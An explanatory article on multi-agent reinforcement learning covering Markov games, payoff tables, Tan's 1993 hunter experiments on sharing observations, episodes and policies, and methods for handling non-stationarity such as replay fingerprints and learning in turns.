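# Independent learning and shared experience in multi-agent reinforcement learning: coordination, communication, teaching and imitation

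## Several learners in one environment: the basic concepts

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot or a trading program in an electronic market. Each agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that have led to higher rewards, without being told which action is right. The field combines reinforcement learning, which originally focused on a single learner, with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of the field concerns the practical choice of whether each agent should learn alone or share experience, advice or even a neural network with the others.

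### What one hunter learns

Suppose two hunters are chasing a prey on a ten-by-ten grid. At every step, each hunter picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, wait, or grab. For now, the second hunter follows a fixed routine, so only the first one learns.

The *state* is the full description of the situation at one step, here the squares of both hunters and the prey. There are a million possible states (100 × 100 × 100) if they may share a square. A hunter's *observation* is the part of the state it sees, which may be only the squares within two steps of its own. After the hunter chooses an *action*, the environment moves to the next state, partly by chance because the prey moves too, and the hunter receives a *reward*, a single number such as 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise.

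What the hunter tries to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a catch ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now and a catch twenty steps away about 0.12, so a quicker catch is better. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, equivalently interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the chase ends after any given step. They stress that γ is part of the task rather than a parameter to tune, because changing it can change which behaviour is optimal.

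A *policy* is the hunter's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. A hunter with a narrow view must instead choose based on what it observes and, usually, what it remembers of earlier observations. For example, a prey that slipped out of sight to the left is probably still on the left. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history, as Amato (2026) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but it may do perfectly well in simple tasks.

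*Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, gets to a policy by way of a table. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the hunter corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s is the state the hunter was in, a the action it took, r the reward it got and s′ the state it landed in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest of the six entries for the new state, which is the value of the best action a′ there. The reward plus the discounted value of a′ gives a new estimate of the value of a, and the bracket is the difference between this estimate and the old entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the old entry. If the entry for "left" is 0.5, the move brings no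 reward, and the best entry in the next state is 0.8, then the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With α = 0.1, the entry rises from 0.5 to 0.522. In this way, value spreads backwards from the catch to the moves that led up to it.

For a lone learner that sees the full state of an unchanging environment, there is a proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values. It needs the learner to go on trying every action in every state for ever, and it needs the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace: the rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite. A rate of 1/k at the k-th visit meets the condition. A constant rate does not, and practitioners mostly use a constant rate anyway because the shrinking one is slow. (The proof also stops applying once other agents learn at the same time.)

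The need to keep trying every action creates the problem of *exploration*. A hunter that always takes the action with the highest entry may never find a better one, but a hunter that keeps experimenting catches little. The usual compromise is the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest entry. An exploration schedule lowers ε as learning goes on. Albrecht and colleagues use one that lowers it linearly from 1 to 0.05 over the first 80,000 steps. Exploration is more disruptive when several agents learn together. With ε = 0.1 and six actions, a single agent departs from its preferred action on about 8 per cent of steps, but in a group of seven, at least one agent does so on about 46 per cent of steps.

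### Learning the policy directly, and reusing old data

A table with a million rows is unwieldy and treats near-identical states as unrelated, so for larger problems a neural network takes its place. *Policy gradient* methods go further and dispense with choosing by value: the network outputs the action probabilities themselves, and learning adjusts its parameters ψ so that actions with good results become more probable. The simplest version waits for the end of the chase and uses the whole return, which varies a great deal from one chase to the next. *Actor-critic* methods reduce that noise with a second estimator. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate V(s) of the return to expect from state s. In the form that Amato gives, the actor's update at step t is

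$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\gamma^t\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)$$

The last factor, a gradient, is the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken more likely. If the step went better than the critic predicted, the bracket is positive and the parameters move in that direction; if it went worse, they move the opposite way. Because the policy is a set of probabilities, the learner explores without a separate exploration rule, at least until the probabilities get close to 0 or 1.

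Both families learn from *transitions*, records of one step that hold the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. A *replay buffer* stores past transitions. The agent draws from it at random, so it can learn from the same step more than once. Random draws also steady the training of a network, because successive steps of one chase are very similar. The buffer usually has a fixed size, and new transitions replace the oldest. A network with memory needs to learn from consecutive steps, so the agent draws sequences for it instead of single transitions.

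Old data fits some methods better than others. Q-learning is *off-policy*: it can learn from transitions that any policy produced, because its target uses the best next action and ignores which action the data-gathering policy actually took next. The actor-critic update above is *on-policy* and assumes that the current policy chose the actions. If an older policy chose them, or a different hunter did, an *importance weight* can correct for the difference. It is the ratio

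$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$$

where π is the policy under training and μ the policy that produced the data. Suppose the current policy grabs with probability 0.6 in some state and the old one grabbed with probability 0.2. Grabs then turn up in the old data a third as often as they should, and a weight of 3 makes up for it. Over a sequence of steps the weights multiply, which is their weakness: ten steps at a modest 1.5 each give a weight of about 58, and a handful of sequences can swamp all the others.

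### The Markov game

If the second hunter also learns, the single-agent model cannot represent its learning. Littman (1994) observed in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the model can treat other agents only as part of the environment, and so as fixed in their behaviour. Littman therefore borrowed the *Markov game* (also known as a stochastic game) from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had described it in 1953.

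A Markov game consists of a set of agents, a set of states S, a set of actions A_i for each agent i, a transition function and one reward function per agent. At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices, and these actions together form the *joint action*. The transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) gives the probability of each next state given the current state and joint action, and the reward function R_i gives agent i its reward. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted return. In the grid example, the transition and reward functions would encode a rule that the prey is caught only if both hunters grab it in the same step. Under this rule, "grab" can be an excellent action or a useless one, depending on what the partner does.

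A Markov game with one agent is the ordinary single-agent model, and one with a single state is a repeated game with a fixed payoff table. If agents see only part of the state, the model also needs an observation function for each agent, and the problem becomes much harder. According to Amato, the worst-case work of finding an optimal policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem for one fully informed agent, but roughly doubly exponentially for a team with partial views.

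### Common, opposed and mixed interests

Small payoff tables isolate how the agents' rewards relate. In each table below, rows are the first agent's actions and columns are the second agent's.

Interests are *common* if every agent receives the same reward. Say the prey will bolt north or south and it takes both hunters to hold it:

| | Hunter 2 north | Hunter 2 south |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 north** | 10 | 0 |
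| **Hunter 1 south** | 0 | 10 |

The hunters' interests do not conflict here, but they can still fail to coordinate. North and south are equally good, provided both hunters choose the same one. A choice among equally workable ways to coordinate is called a *convention*.

Interests are *opposed* if one agent's gain is the other's loss, so that the rewards sum to zero. Make the prey the second agent and let a single hunter guess which way it will run:

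| | Prey north | Prey south |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter north** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Hunter south** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Any fixed choice loses to an opponent that has worked it out. The safe policy for each side is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees an average of 0. Littman makes the same point with rock, paper, scissors. This matters for the choice of algorithm because an agent that always takes the highest entry in its Q-table has one definite action per state and cannot choose at random.

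Most situations are *mixed*. Suppose each hunter keeps the larger share of a catch made on its own side of the grid, the first hunter's side being north, and each can find small game there alone:

| | Hunter 2 north | Hunter 2 south |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 north** | 10, 7 | 2, 2 |
| **Hunter 1 south** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both would rather hunt together than apart, and they disagree about where.

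### Best response, equilibrium and the best joint outcome

A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the highest possible return given the other agents' policies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite payoff table has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise. In the mixed table above, both hunters going north is an equilibrium, and so is both going south. To test whether a set of policies is an equilibrium, one can fix all policies but one, solve the remaining single-agent problem to see whether that agent can earn a higher return, and repeat this for each agent.

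None of this makes an equilibrium good. The Stag Hunt, an old example in game theory, has two hunters who can go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. With the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use:

| | Hunter 2 stag | Hunter 2 hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1 hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting hare is an equilibrium, because a hunter that switches to stag alone drops from 2 to 0. Both hunting stag is also an equilibrium, and gives each hunter 4. Hunting stag has the higher average payoff only if the partner hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time.

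In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent receives a reward of −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 0 and its partner receives −5. Defecting is the best response to either action, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Unlike in the Stag Hunt, the agents have no better equilibrium to find.

The *best joint outcome* is easy to define only when agents have common interests, in which case it is the joint policy with the highest shared return. When interests differ, the weakest sensible requirement is Pareto optimality, meaning that no other joint policy makes some agent better off and none worse off. Mutual hare-hunting is not Pareto optimal. In a game of pure opposition, however, every outcome is, so the criterion rules nothing out. It also doesn't distinguish between north and south in the mixed table. A stronger standard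 is to maximize the sum of all returns, but north and south tie on that too, with a total of 17 each.

Some theorems guarantee only an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε if it alone changes its policy (this ε is unrelated to the one used in exploration). The rewards in such a near-equilibrium can be far from those in an exact equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues construct a reward table whose only exact equilibrium gives each agent 100, but which also has a near-equilibrium, with ε = 1, that gives each agent 1.

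### Independent and joint-action learners

An *independent learner* ignores the other agents' actions and treats those agents as part of the environment. It learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, and stores a value Q_i(s, a_i) for each of its own actions. A *joint-action learner* also observes the other agents' actions and stores a value Q_i(s, a₁, …, a_N) for every joint action. Amato traces the distinction to Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier, who drew it in 1998 for games with a single state.

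The common-interest table shows why the extra column helps. Suppose hunter 1 goes north twice, and hunter 2 goes north the first time and south the second. The rewards are 10 and 0. An independent learner records both under "north", so its estimate moves towards the average of 5, and it has no record of why the results differed. A joint-action learner records 10 under "north, north" and 0 under "north, south". It still cannot choose its partner's action, so it must also predict that action, for instance from a count of past choices. If the partner has gone north seven times in ten, the expected reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for north and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for south.

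Learning values for joint actions requires a much larger table. Seven agents with six actions each need 7 × 6 = 42 values per state if they learn independently. A table of joint actions needs 6⁷ = 279,936 values per state, or close to two million in total if each agent keeps its own. The agents must also try each joint action in a state before its entry is informative. The table grows exponentially with the number of agents if each added agent brings its own set of actions, as on the grid. Agents Lab's *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* gives a counterexample in which N agents divide 1,000 control variables among themselves. Each variable has k settings, so there are k¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions for any N.

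A joint-action learner is one agent among several and chooses only its own action. A *central learner* is a single policy that chooses the joint action for all agents, which requires a channel to every agent at all times. In centralised training, a looser arrangement, agents use one another's information while learning and then act on their own observations. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, found that the literature uses "joint-action learner" both for the autonomous agent described here and for a central learner, so a published comparison of "independent" with "joint-action" learning may be a comparison with central control.

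## The 1993 hunter experiments: learning alone and learning with others

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (1993), Ming Tan of GTE Laboratories investigated whether cooperating agents learn better than the same number of agents that never communicate, and examined the drawbacks of cooperation. Tan knew of no earlier study that had made this comparison.

The study distinguishes three things that agents can share: *sensation*, which is what an agent currently perceives; an *episode*, which is a sequence of the agent's past transitions; and the *policy* the agent has learned so far. Exchanging episodes is an early form of what researchers now call experience sharing. Sharing sensation is a hand-designed forerunner of later work in which agents learned to compose their own messages.

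### The grid and the hunters

Hunters and prey live on a square grid and can move up, down, left or right. They can share a square, so they never block each other. The prey move at random and never learn, so the task stays equally hard as the hunters improve. A hunter receives a positive reward for a capture and a penalty for every move without one.

Each hunter sees prey only within a fixed number of squares, called its visual depth. It observes the relative position of the nearest prey, so (−2, 2) means the prey is two squares to the left and two squares down. When no prey is in view, the hunter always gets the same default observation. A visual depth of 4, for example, gives 9 × 9 = 81 positions plus the default, or 82 perceptual states, and with four actions the Q-table has only 328 entries. The drawback is that the hunter, which has no memory, cannot distinguish between situations in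 which the prey is out of sight.

The hunters learn by Q-learning, but they explore differently from the ε-greedy learners described earlier. They pick action a in perceptual state x with probability

$$p(a|x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q(x,a_k)/T}}$$

This is the Boltzmann distribution, and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. If T is 0.5 and one action's value is 0.5 higher than another's, the hunter picks the higher-valued action about 2.7 times as often. At a lower temperature, the same difference in value would make the hunter favor that action more strongly.

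Each trial ended with the first capture. Tan counted the steps per trial during training, while the hunters were still exploring, and again in a test after their performance had settled, when they always took the action with the highest value. Some kinds of sharing improved one of these measures without changing the other.

### Sharing what the hunters see

To separate seeing from hunting, Tan began with one hunter, one prey and a scout that could not capture prey. The scout moved at random and reported its action and observation at every step. The hunter had the scout's starting position, so it could track the scout and locate the prey by adding relative positions. For example, if the scout is at (3, −1) relative to the hunter and the prey is at (2, 1) relative to the scout, the prey is at (5, 0) relative to the hunter. The hunter used the scout's report only when it could not see the prey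 itself.

The hunter with a scout needed fewer steps in both training and test, and its advantage grew with the scout's visual depth, although with one of the three scouts the gain in training was not statistically significant. The scout's reports enlarged the hunter's table, because prey could now appear at distances the hunter had never seen before, but the benefit of the extra information outweighed the disadvantage of the extra entries.

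Then Tan replaced the scout with a second hunter, and each hunter scouted for the other. This time the result depended on how far they could see. The table compares these mutual scouts with two independent hunters of the same visual depth:

| Visual depth | Steps in training | Steps in test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | Worse | Same |
| Middle | Same | Better |
| Widest | Better | Better |

Tan's explanation for the narrow case is that a short-sighted hunter soon loses sight of moving prey. Its partner heads for the reported position, but the reports stop before it arrives, so it has little chance to learn how to close the distance. It also still has the larger table to fill. The extra information slowed learning but did not lead the hunters to a worse policy.

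### Sharing policies and episodes

For the next experiments, Tan removed the scouting and kept two hunters and one prey, which either hunter could catch alone. Tan then tested whether a hunter learns faster with a partner.

In the simplest arrangement, the hunters acted separately but shared a policy by updating a single Q-table, which therefore received two updates per step instead of one. In a looser arrangement, each hunter kept its own table and they averaged the tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps. Averaging lets one hunter benefit from parts of the task that only the other has explored, but it also dilutes what each has learned. For example, an entry of 0.8 becomes 0.4 if the partner has not yet updated its own entry from 0. The best averaging interval depended on the visual depth. Tan suggested, but did not test, that a hunter might adopt its partner's choice only where it had little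 confidence in its own.

In the episode exchange, a hunter that caught the prey sent its partner the whole sequence of observations, actions and rewards that led to the capture. The partner replayed the sequence in order and updated its own table as if it had made the moves itself. Q-learning allows this because it is off-policy. The two hunters can differ as long as each can interpret the other's records, whereas a common policy requires them to have the same senses and actions.

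All of these methods beat independent learning by a statistically significant margin early in the 500 trials that Tan plotted, but none changed the final performance. Tan found no conclusive evidence that one way of sharing between peers was better than another. Novices benefited more from the episodes of an expert, a hunter programmed to take the shortest path to the prey, than from anything their peers shared. This made the experiment an early case of learning from demonstrations.

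The methods differ more in how much communication they need. Tan gave upper bounds on the information that each hunter sends per step. For example, with two hunters, a visual depth of 4 and 16 bits per Q-value, an observation needs 7 bits, an action 2 and a reward 1.

| Method | What a hunter sends | Bits per step in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual scouting | Observation and action | 9 |
| One common policy | Observation, action and reward | 10 |
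| Exchanged episodes | Observation, action and reward, for each step of a successful episode | up to 10 |
| Averaging every 10 steps | The whole table | 820 |
| Averaging every 200 steps | The whole table | 41 |

Exchanging episodes or tables takes more communication as the number of hunters grows, because each hunter sends its records to all the others. The table also grows with the number of perceptual states, so averaging is practical only when policies are small or averaged infrequently.

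### How much another agent's experience is worth

Tan cites a theoretical result on pooled experience from Whitehead (1991). If n Q-learners start with no knowledge of a task and each learns from the states, actions and rewards of all the others as if they were its own, the expected time to learn the best route to the goal falls towards the minimum possible at a rate of order 1/n. The proof assumes that every agent perceives the others' experience without error, that actions have deterministic results, and that the only reward comes at the goal. Tan's hunters do not meet the last two conditions, because their prey wanders and they are penalised for each move.

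A speed-up of this kind is modest when the search is hard. An untrained Q-learner in Whitehead's model moves at random until it reaches the goal. If 55 per cent of the random moves that change its distance from the goal lead away from it, each extra step of maximum distance multiplies the search time by about 1.22, and fifty extra steps multiply it by more than 20,000. Ten novices who watch one another might cut that time to a tenth. Watching a skilled agent helps far more, because under suitable conditions the novice's learning time no longer depends on the size of the space. This is consistent with the large effect of Tan's expert.

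Tan compared hunters after equal numbers of trials, so the experiment does not show whether sharing did anything beyond supplying more data. Berenji and Vengerov, in *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later compared policies trained on equal amounts of data in a different task. Their agents roam a 20-by-20 grid and learn which of ten "opportunities" are worth pursuing. These appear at random, give a reward to the agent that reaches them and expire after a while. Three agents, each alone in its own copy of the world, trained one common policy for 200 steps and earned an average of 7.63 per step. Three agents that learned independently for 600 steps earned 7.61, so sharing helped almost exactly as much as tripling the training time. When the penalty for movement was five times larger, agents that shared a policy earned 6.32 and independent agents 6.04.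 Berenji and Vengerov attribute this difference to penalties that the agents could not fully observe, which mattered more in that version.

Sharing a policy, however, lowered rewards when the agents had to compete for the same opportunities. After 200 steps of training, two agents in one 20-by-40 world earned 3.23 per step if they learned independently and 1.61 if they shared a policy. When each agent had its own half of the world, they earned 5.48 with independent learning and 6.24 with a shared policy. Berenji and Vengerov suspect that agents with the same policy pursue the same opportunities and interfere with each other. Another of their experiments supports this explanation: three agents in one world earned 3.80 when they shared a policy among themselves, but 6.68 when each shared a policy with a counterpart in a parallel world.

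Tan's design could not have exposed this problem. Two hunters that can stand on the same square and catch the prey alone hardly interfere with each other, except that one hunter's capture ends the other's trial. Behaving identically therefore does very little to hurt their performance. Tan's finding that a common policy speeds up learning without reducing final performance holds for such agents, but it should not be extended to agents that need to divide up the work. Tan left open whether identical agents can learn to specialise.

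### Catching a prey together

In the last set of experiments, both hunters had to be on the prey's square or next to it to make a capture. Tan ran this joint task with two prey and with one, for 10,000 trials, and compared three kinds of hunter.

Independent hunters saw only the nearest prey. With two prey on the grid, each hunter tended to learn to walk straight towards one. The hunters made the catch and received the reward if they chose the same prey, but failed and received the penalty if they chose different ones, although the two situations had looked the same to each hunter. Their performance kept fluctuating and did not improve much with further training.

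*Passively observing* hunters also saw their partner's relative position when it was in view. They sent each other nothing, so the only added burden was a larger table. At a visual depth of 4, the number of perceptual states rose from 82 to 82 × 82 = 6,724, and each further partner would multiply it by 82. These hunters were slower than the independent ones at first, but overtook them early in the run and ended well ahead.

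*Mutual-scouting* hunters also exchanged their observations and locations, which added still more states. They learned most slowly at first but performed best in the end.

Independent hunters still did worst with a single prey, even though both could simply head for it, and the order of the three kinds was the same as before. Tan took this as a sign that hunters who know where their partner is learn better ways to close in, perhaps a sort of herding, but did not identify the patterns. The published learning curves for the joint tasks show typical runs rather than averages, so they are better evidence for the large differences between the three kinds than for the exact trial at which one overtook another.

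The passive observers, which Tan calls "cooperative", are independent learners in the sense defined earlier, because they never record their partner's actions. They differ from Tan's "independent" hunters by observing more. The results on the joint task are therefore evidence that agents should perceive their partners, but they do not show whether agents should learn the values of joint actions.

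The experiment also leaves some doubt about why the independent hunters fluctuated. Tan's explanation is that they could not tell a nearby partner from a distant one. But the partner was learning too, and a change in its behavior would alter the results of the same move even if nothing else changed. Tan never paired a learning hunter with a partner whose policy was fixed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of not seeing the partner from that of the partner's learning.

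## Why simultaneous learning makes the environment non-stationary

Tan's independent hunters kept fluctuating, possibly because each hunter's partner was learning too. When a partner learns, the same move in the same state can start to bring different results, even though the rules of the chase stay the same. This is called *non-stationarity*, or the moving-target problem. A lone learner's environment can also change on its own, but among several learners the change comes from the other agents. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that this effect is stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies.

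### The environment one agent faces

Suppose for a moment that all agents except agent i keep their policies fixed. Write a₋ᵢ for the others' actions and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) for the probability that they choose those actions in state s. Averaging the true transition and reward functions over the others' choices gives the environment that agent i faces:

$$\bar T_i(s'|s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\, T(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

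$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\, R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

These two functions define an ordinary single-agent problem. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that this problem is exactly equivalent to the full game for agent i if the others' policies depend only on the state and stay fixed during an episode. Whatever policy agent i follows, each sequence of states then has the same probability in both, and the agent earns the same expected return.

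T and R_i are the rules of the game, and learning doesn't change them. But π₋ᵢ appears in both averages, so the averages change when the other agents update their policies, unless those agents' actions don't affect the outcome. A stationary game can therefore give each learner a non-stationary problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy stays the same.

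For example, suppose an agent that goes left gets a reward of 1 if its partner also goes left and 0 otherwise, while going right always gives 0.5. When the partner goes left 80 per cent of the time, the expected reward for going left is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so left is the best response. If the partner shifts to going left only 20 per cent of the time, that expected reward falls to 0.2 and the best response becomes right.

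### Which assumption of the convergence proof fails

The convergence proof for Q-learning requires an agent to keep trying every action, shrink its learning rate, and draw all its experience from the same transition and reward functions. An agent learning alongside other learners can still meet the first two conditions, but it cannot ensure the third. The third does hold if all the other agents keep to a fixed joint policy, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that the agent's Q-learning estimates then converge to the optimal values against that policy. If the others keep changing their policies, there is no single set of values to converge to.

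The shrinking learning rate can then do harm. With a rate of 1/k at the k-th try, the estimate in the example is a plain average of all rewards so far. After 1,000 tries with the old partner it is near 0.8, and it needs another 1,000 with the new one to fall to 0.5. With a constant rate of 0.1, it falls to 0.5 in about seven tries. This is a better reason than impatience for practitioners to use constant rates, although the estimate then never settles completely.

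The proof also relies on the *Markov property*: the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A learning partner violates this property too. Suppose two chases lead to the same position, but in one the partner has just earned a reward for going left. Its Q-table then differs between the two cases, and so does its next move. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent et al., 2011) turns this intuition into formal conditions, which depend on whether the agents' learning paths diverge and whether an agent can observe the effects of the others' actions.

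### Learning, exploration and chance

If the hunter goes left and receives 0 where it used to receive 1, there are several possible explanations. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, treat three of them as separate problems:

| Source of change | What happened | What the hunter should do |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's learning | The partner now prefers right | Replace the old estimate |
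| The partner's exploration | The partner prefers left but tried right once | Mostly ignore it |
| Chance | Both went left and the prey escaped anyway | Include it in the average |

An independent learner sees the same 0 in all three cases. A high learning rate helps it follow a partner that has really changed, but makes it overreact to exploration and bad luck. A low rate reduces the overreaction but makes the learner slow to adapt when the partner does change.

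The noise from exploration grows with the group. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ten agents each explore 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one is exploring on a given step is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Only about one step in three therefore gives information about the value of the team's preferred joint action. To reduce the chance to 10 per cent, each agent would have to explore only about 1 per cent of the time, and would learn about its own options much more slowly.

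Matignon and colleagues describe a vicious circle that can follow when one agent explores. The others adapt as though it had changed its policy, and their adaptation disturbs the first agent. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes two scales of this disturbance. At the scale of single actions, an exploring partner may cause a collision or a detour. At the scale of whole trajectories, it may change how the episode ends, and therefore the return for all the agent's earlier actions. Agents can reduce these disturbances by exploring at the same time, or by giving less weight to worse-than-expected results, as the optimistic updates in the next section do.

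An exploration schedule alone also makes the environment drift. If a partner has two actions and always prefers left, it goes left half the time when ε is 1 and 97.5 per cent of the time when ε is 0.05. The value of going left rises from 0.5 to 0.975 even though the partner's preference never changes.

### Old transitions in the replay buffer

A learner without a replay buffer can at least follow its partner's changes with some delay, but a learner with one keeps training on experience generated under the partner's old policies. If half the transitions in the example come from before the shift and half from after it, the average reward for going left is 0.5, which was correct in neither period. Q-learning's ability to learn off-policy does not help, because it allows for changes in the agent's own policy, while the stored rewards and next states depended on the partner's old policy.

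Some early systems with deep networks simply switched replay off or kept only recent transitions, as *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to keep the old data. Their first method applies importance weights to the other agents' policies. Each stored transition includes the probability with which the others chose their actions at the time. During training, the learner multiplies the transition's error by

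$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i}|s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i}|s)}$$

With 100 transitions from each period, the example works out as follows:

| Period | Partner's action | Transitions | Reward | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Left | 80 | 1 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 20 |
| Before | Right | 20 | 0 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 80 |
| After | Left | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| After | Right | 80 | 0 | 1 | 80 |

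The weighted average is 40 / 200 = 0.2, the correct current value, but this estimate is noisier because 20 of the old transitions now carry four-fifths of the old data's weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 100 old transitions count as only about 31 unweighted ones. With several partners the ratios multiply, so three partners that each contribute a factor of 4 give a weight of 64.

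The method also needs the other agents' action probabilities, which an independent learner does not have, so it is a form of centralised training. It is exact only if the agents see the full state. Otherwise the others' actions depend on what they have observed, and the simple ratio is an approximation.

The second method labels old data instead of reweighting it. If an agent's value estimates took the other agents' policies as an input, the problem would be stationary again, but those policies are neural networks with far too many parameters to use as an input. Foerster and colleagues observed that the buffer contains only transitions recorded under the policies the others followed during training. These policies form a single sequence, so it should be enough to know when in training each transition was recorded. Their label, or *fingerprint*, consists of the training iteration and the exploration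 rate ε. In the example, the agent could learn that going left was worth 0.8 early on and is worth 0.2 now, without mixing the two.

They tested both methods in battles from the video game StarCraft, with three marines against three and five against five. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only the area around it. The reward was the damage done to the enemy plus the team's health at the end. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and ε fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500.

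Agents without replay did poorly, and even uncorrected replay did better in every case. Stale data was therefore less harmful here than a lack of varied data, because agents without a buffer overfitted to their current behaviour once exploration became rare. Among networks without memory, importance weights brought a slight further improvement and fingerprints a large one, but combining the two brought no additional gain.

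Low exploration explains much of the weights' disappointing results. When policies are nearly deterministic, the partners would now almost never take most of their old actions, so most weights are close to zero and few transitions contribute. Foerster and colleagues also limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2 to control their variance, which introduces bias. In the example above, reducing the weight of 4 to 2 would give an estimate of 0.25 instead of 0.2.

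Recurrent networks, which have memory, gained less. Neither correction helped them in the three-marine battles, though fingerprints helped in the five-marine ones. A recurrent network can often detect from the units' movements whether an episode comes from early in training, when everyone acts at random. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this by predicting ε fairly well from the network's internal state, even without a fingerprint.

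### Learning in turns or at different speeds

Agents can delay their policy changes instead of correcting the data. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) divides training into long phases. During a phase, every agent updates its Q-table but keeps the same policy, apart from occasional exploratory actions at a fixed rate. It uses the table to choose a new policy only at the end of the phase. Each agent therefore faces a stationary environment within each phase.

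The phases do not have to start and end together. In a simulation in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023), two players had to choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. Each player drew its phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, so one could change policy in the middle of the other's phase. After about 40,000 steps, or four phases of average length, they were at an equilibrium in more than 98 per cent of trials.

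A stricter arrangement lets only one agent learn at a time. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can matter with three agents that estimate a hidden number. Each agent gets its own noisy reading and multiplies it by a factor K, and the team's estimate is the average of the three results. With the variances they chose (1 for the number and 0.5 for the noise), agent 1's best response to the other two is

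$$K_1 = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}(K_2 + K_3)$$

and likewise for the others. The best joint solution is K = 6/7, or about 0.86, for everyone. Starting from zero, the factors develop like this:

| Round | All three respond at once | Agents 1, 2 and 3 respond in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 each | 2.00, 0.67, 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.67 each | 1.41, 0.91, 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.89 each | 1.09, 0.97, 0.63 |
| 4 | −1.85 each | 0.93, 0.96, 0.74 |

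When all three agents jump to their best responses at once, each corrects the team's whole error as if the other two would not change. Together they overshoot, and the error grows by a third every round. They converge if they take turns responding. They can also converge while learning at the same time if each agent moves only halfway to its best response in each round.

Nekoei and colleagues prove that learning in turns works in general for agents with common interests. No turn can lower the shared return, and the return has an upper bound, so it must converge. At the point of convergence, no agent can improve the return alone, but this equilibrium may still be a poor one. The argument fails when agents have opposed interests, and their learning can then cycle.

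Taking turns is slow because all agents but one are idle. Nekoei and colleagues therefore let every agent learn, one at a high rate and the rest at a low rate, and rotated the fast role. They tested this on 12 cooperative tasks with two to ten agents, using Q-learning and PPO, an actor-critic method that clips its policy updates. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Mean, one learning rate | Mean, two learning rates |
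|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.363 | 0.404 |
| Independent PPO | 0.534 | 0.599 |

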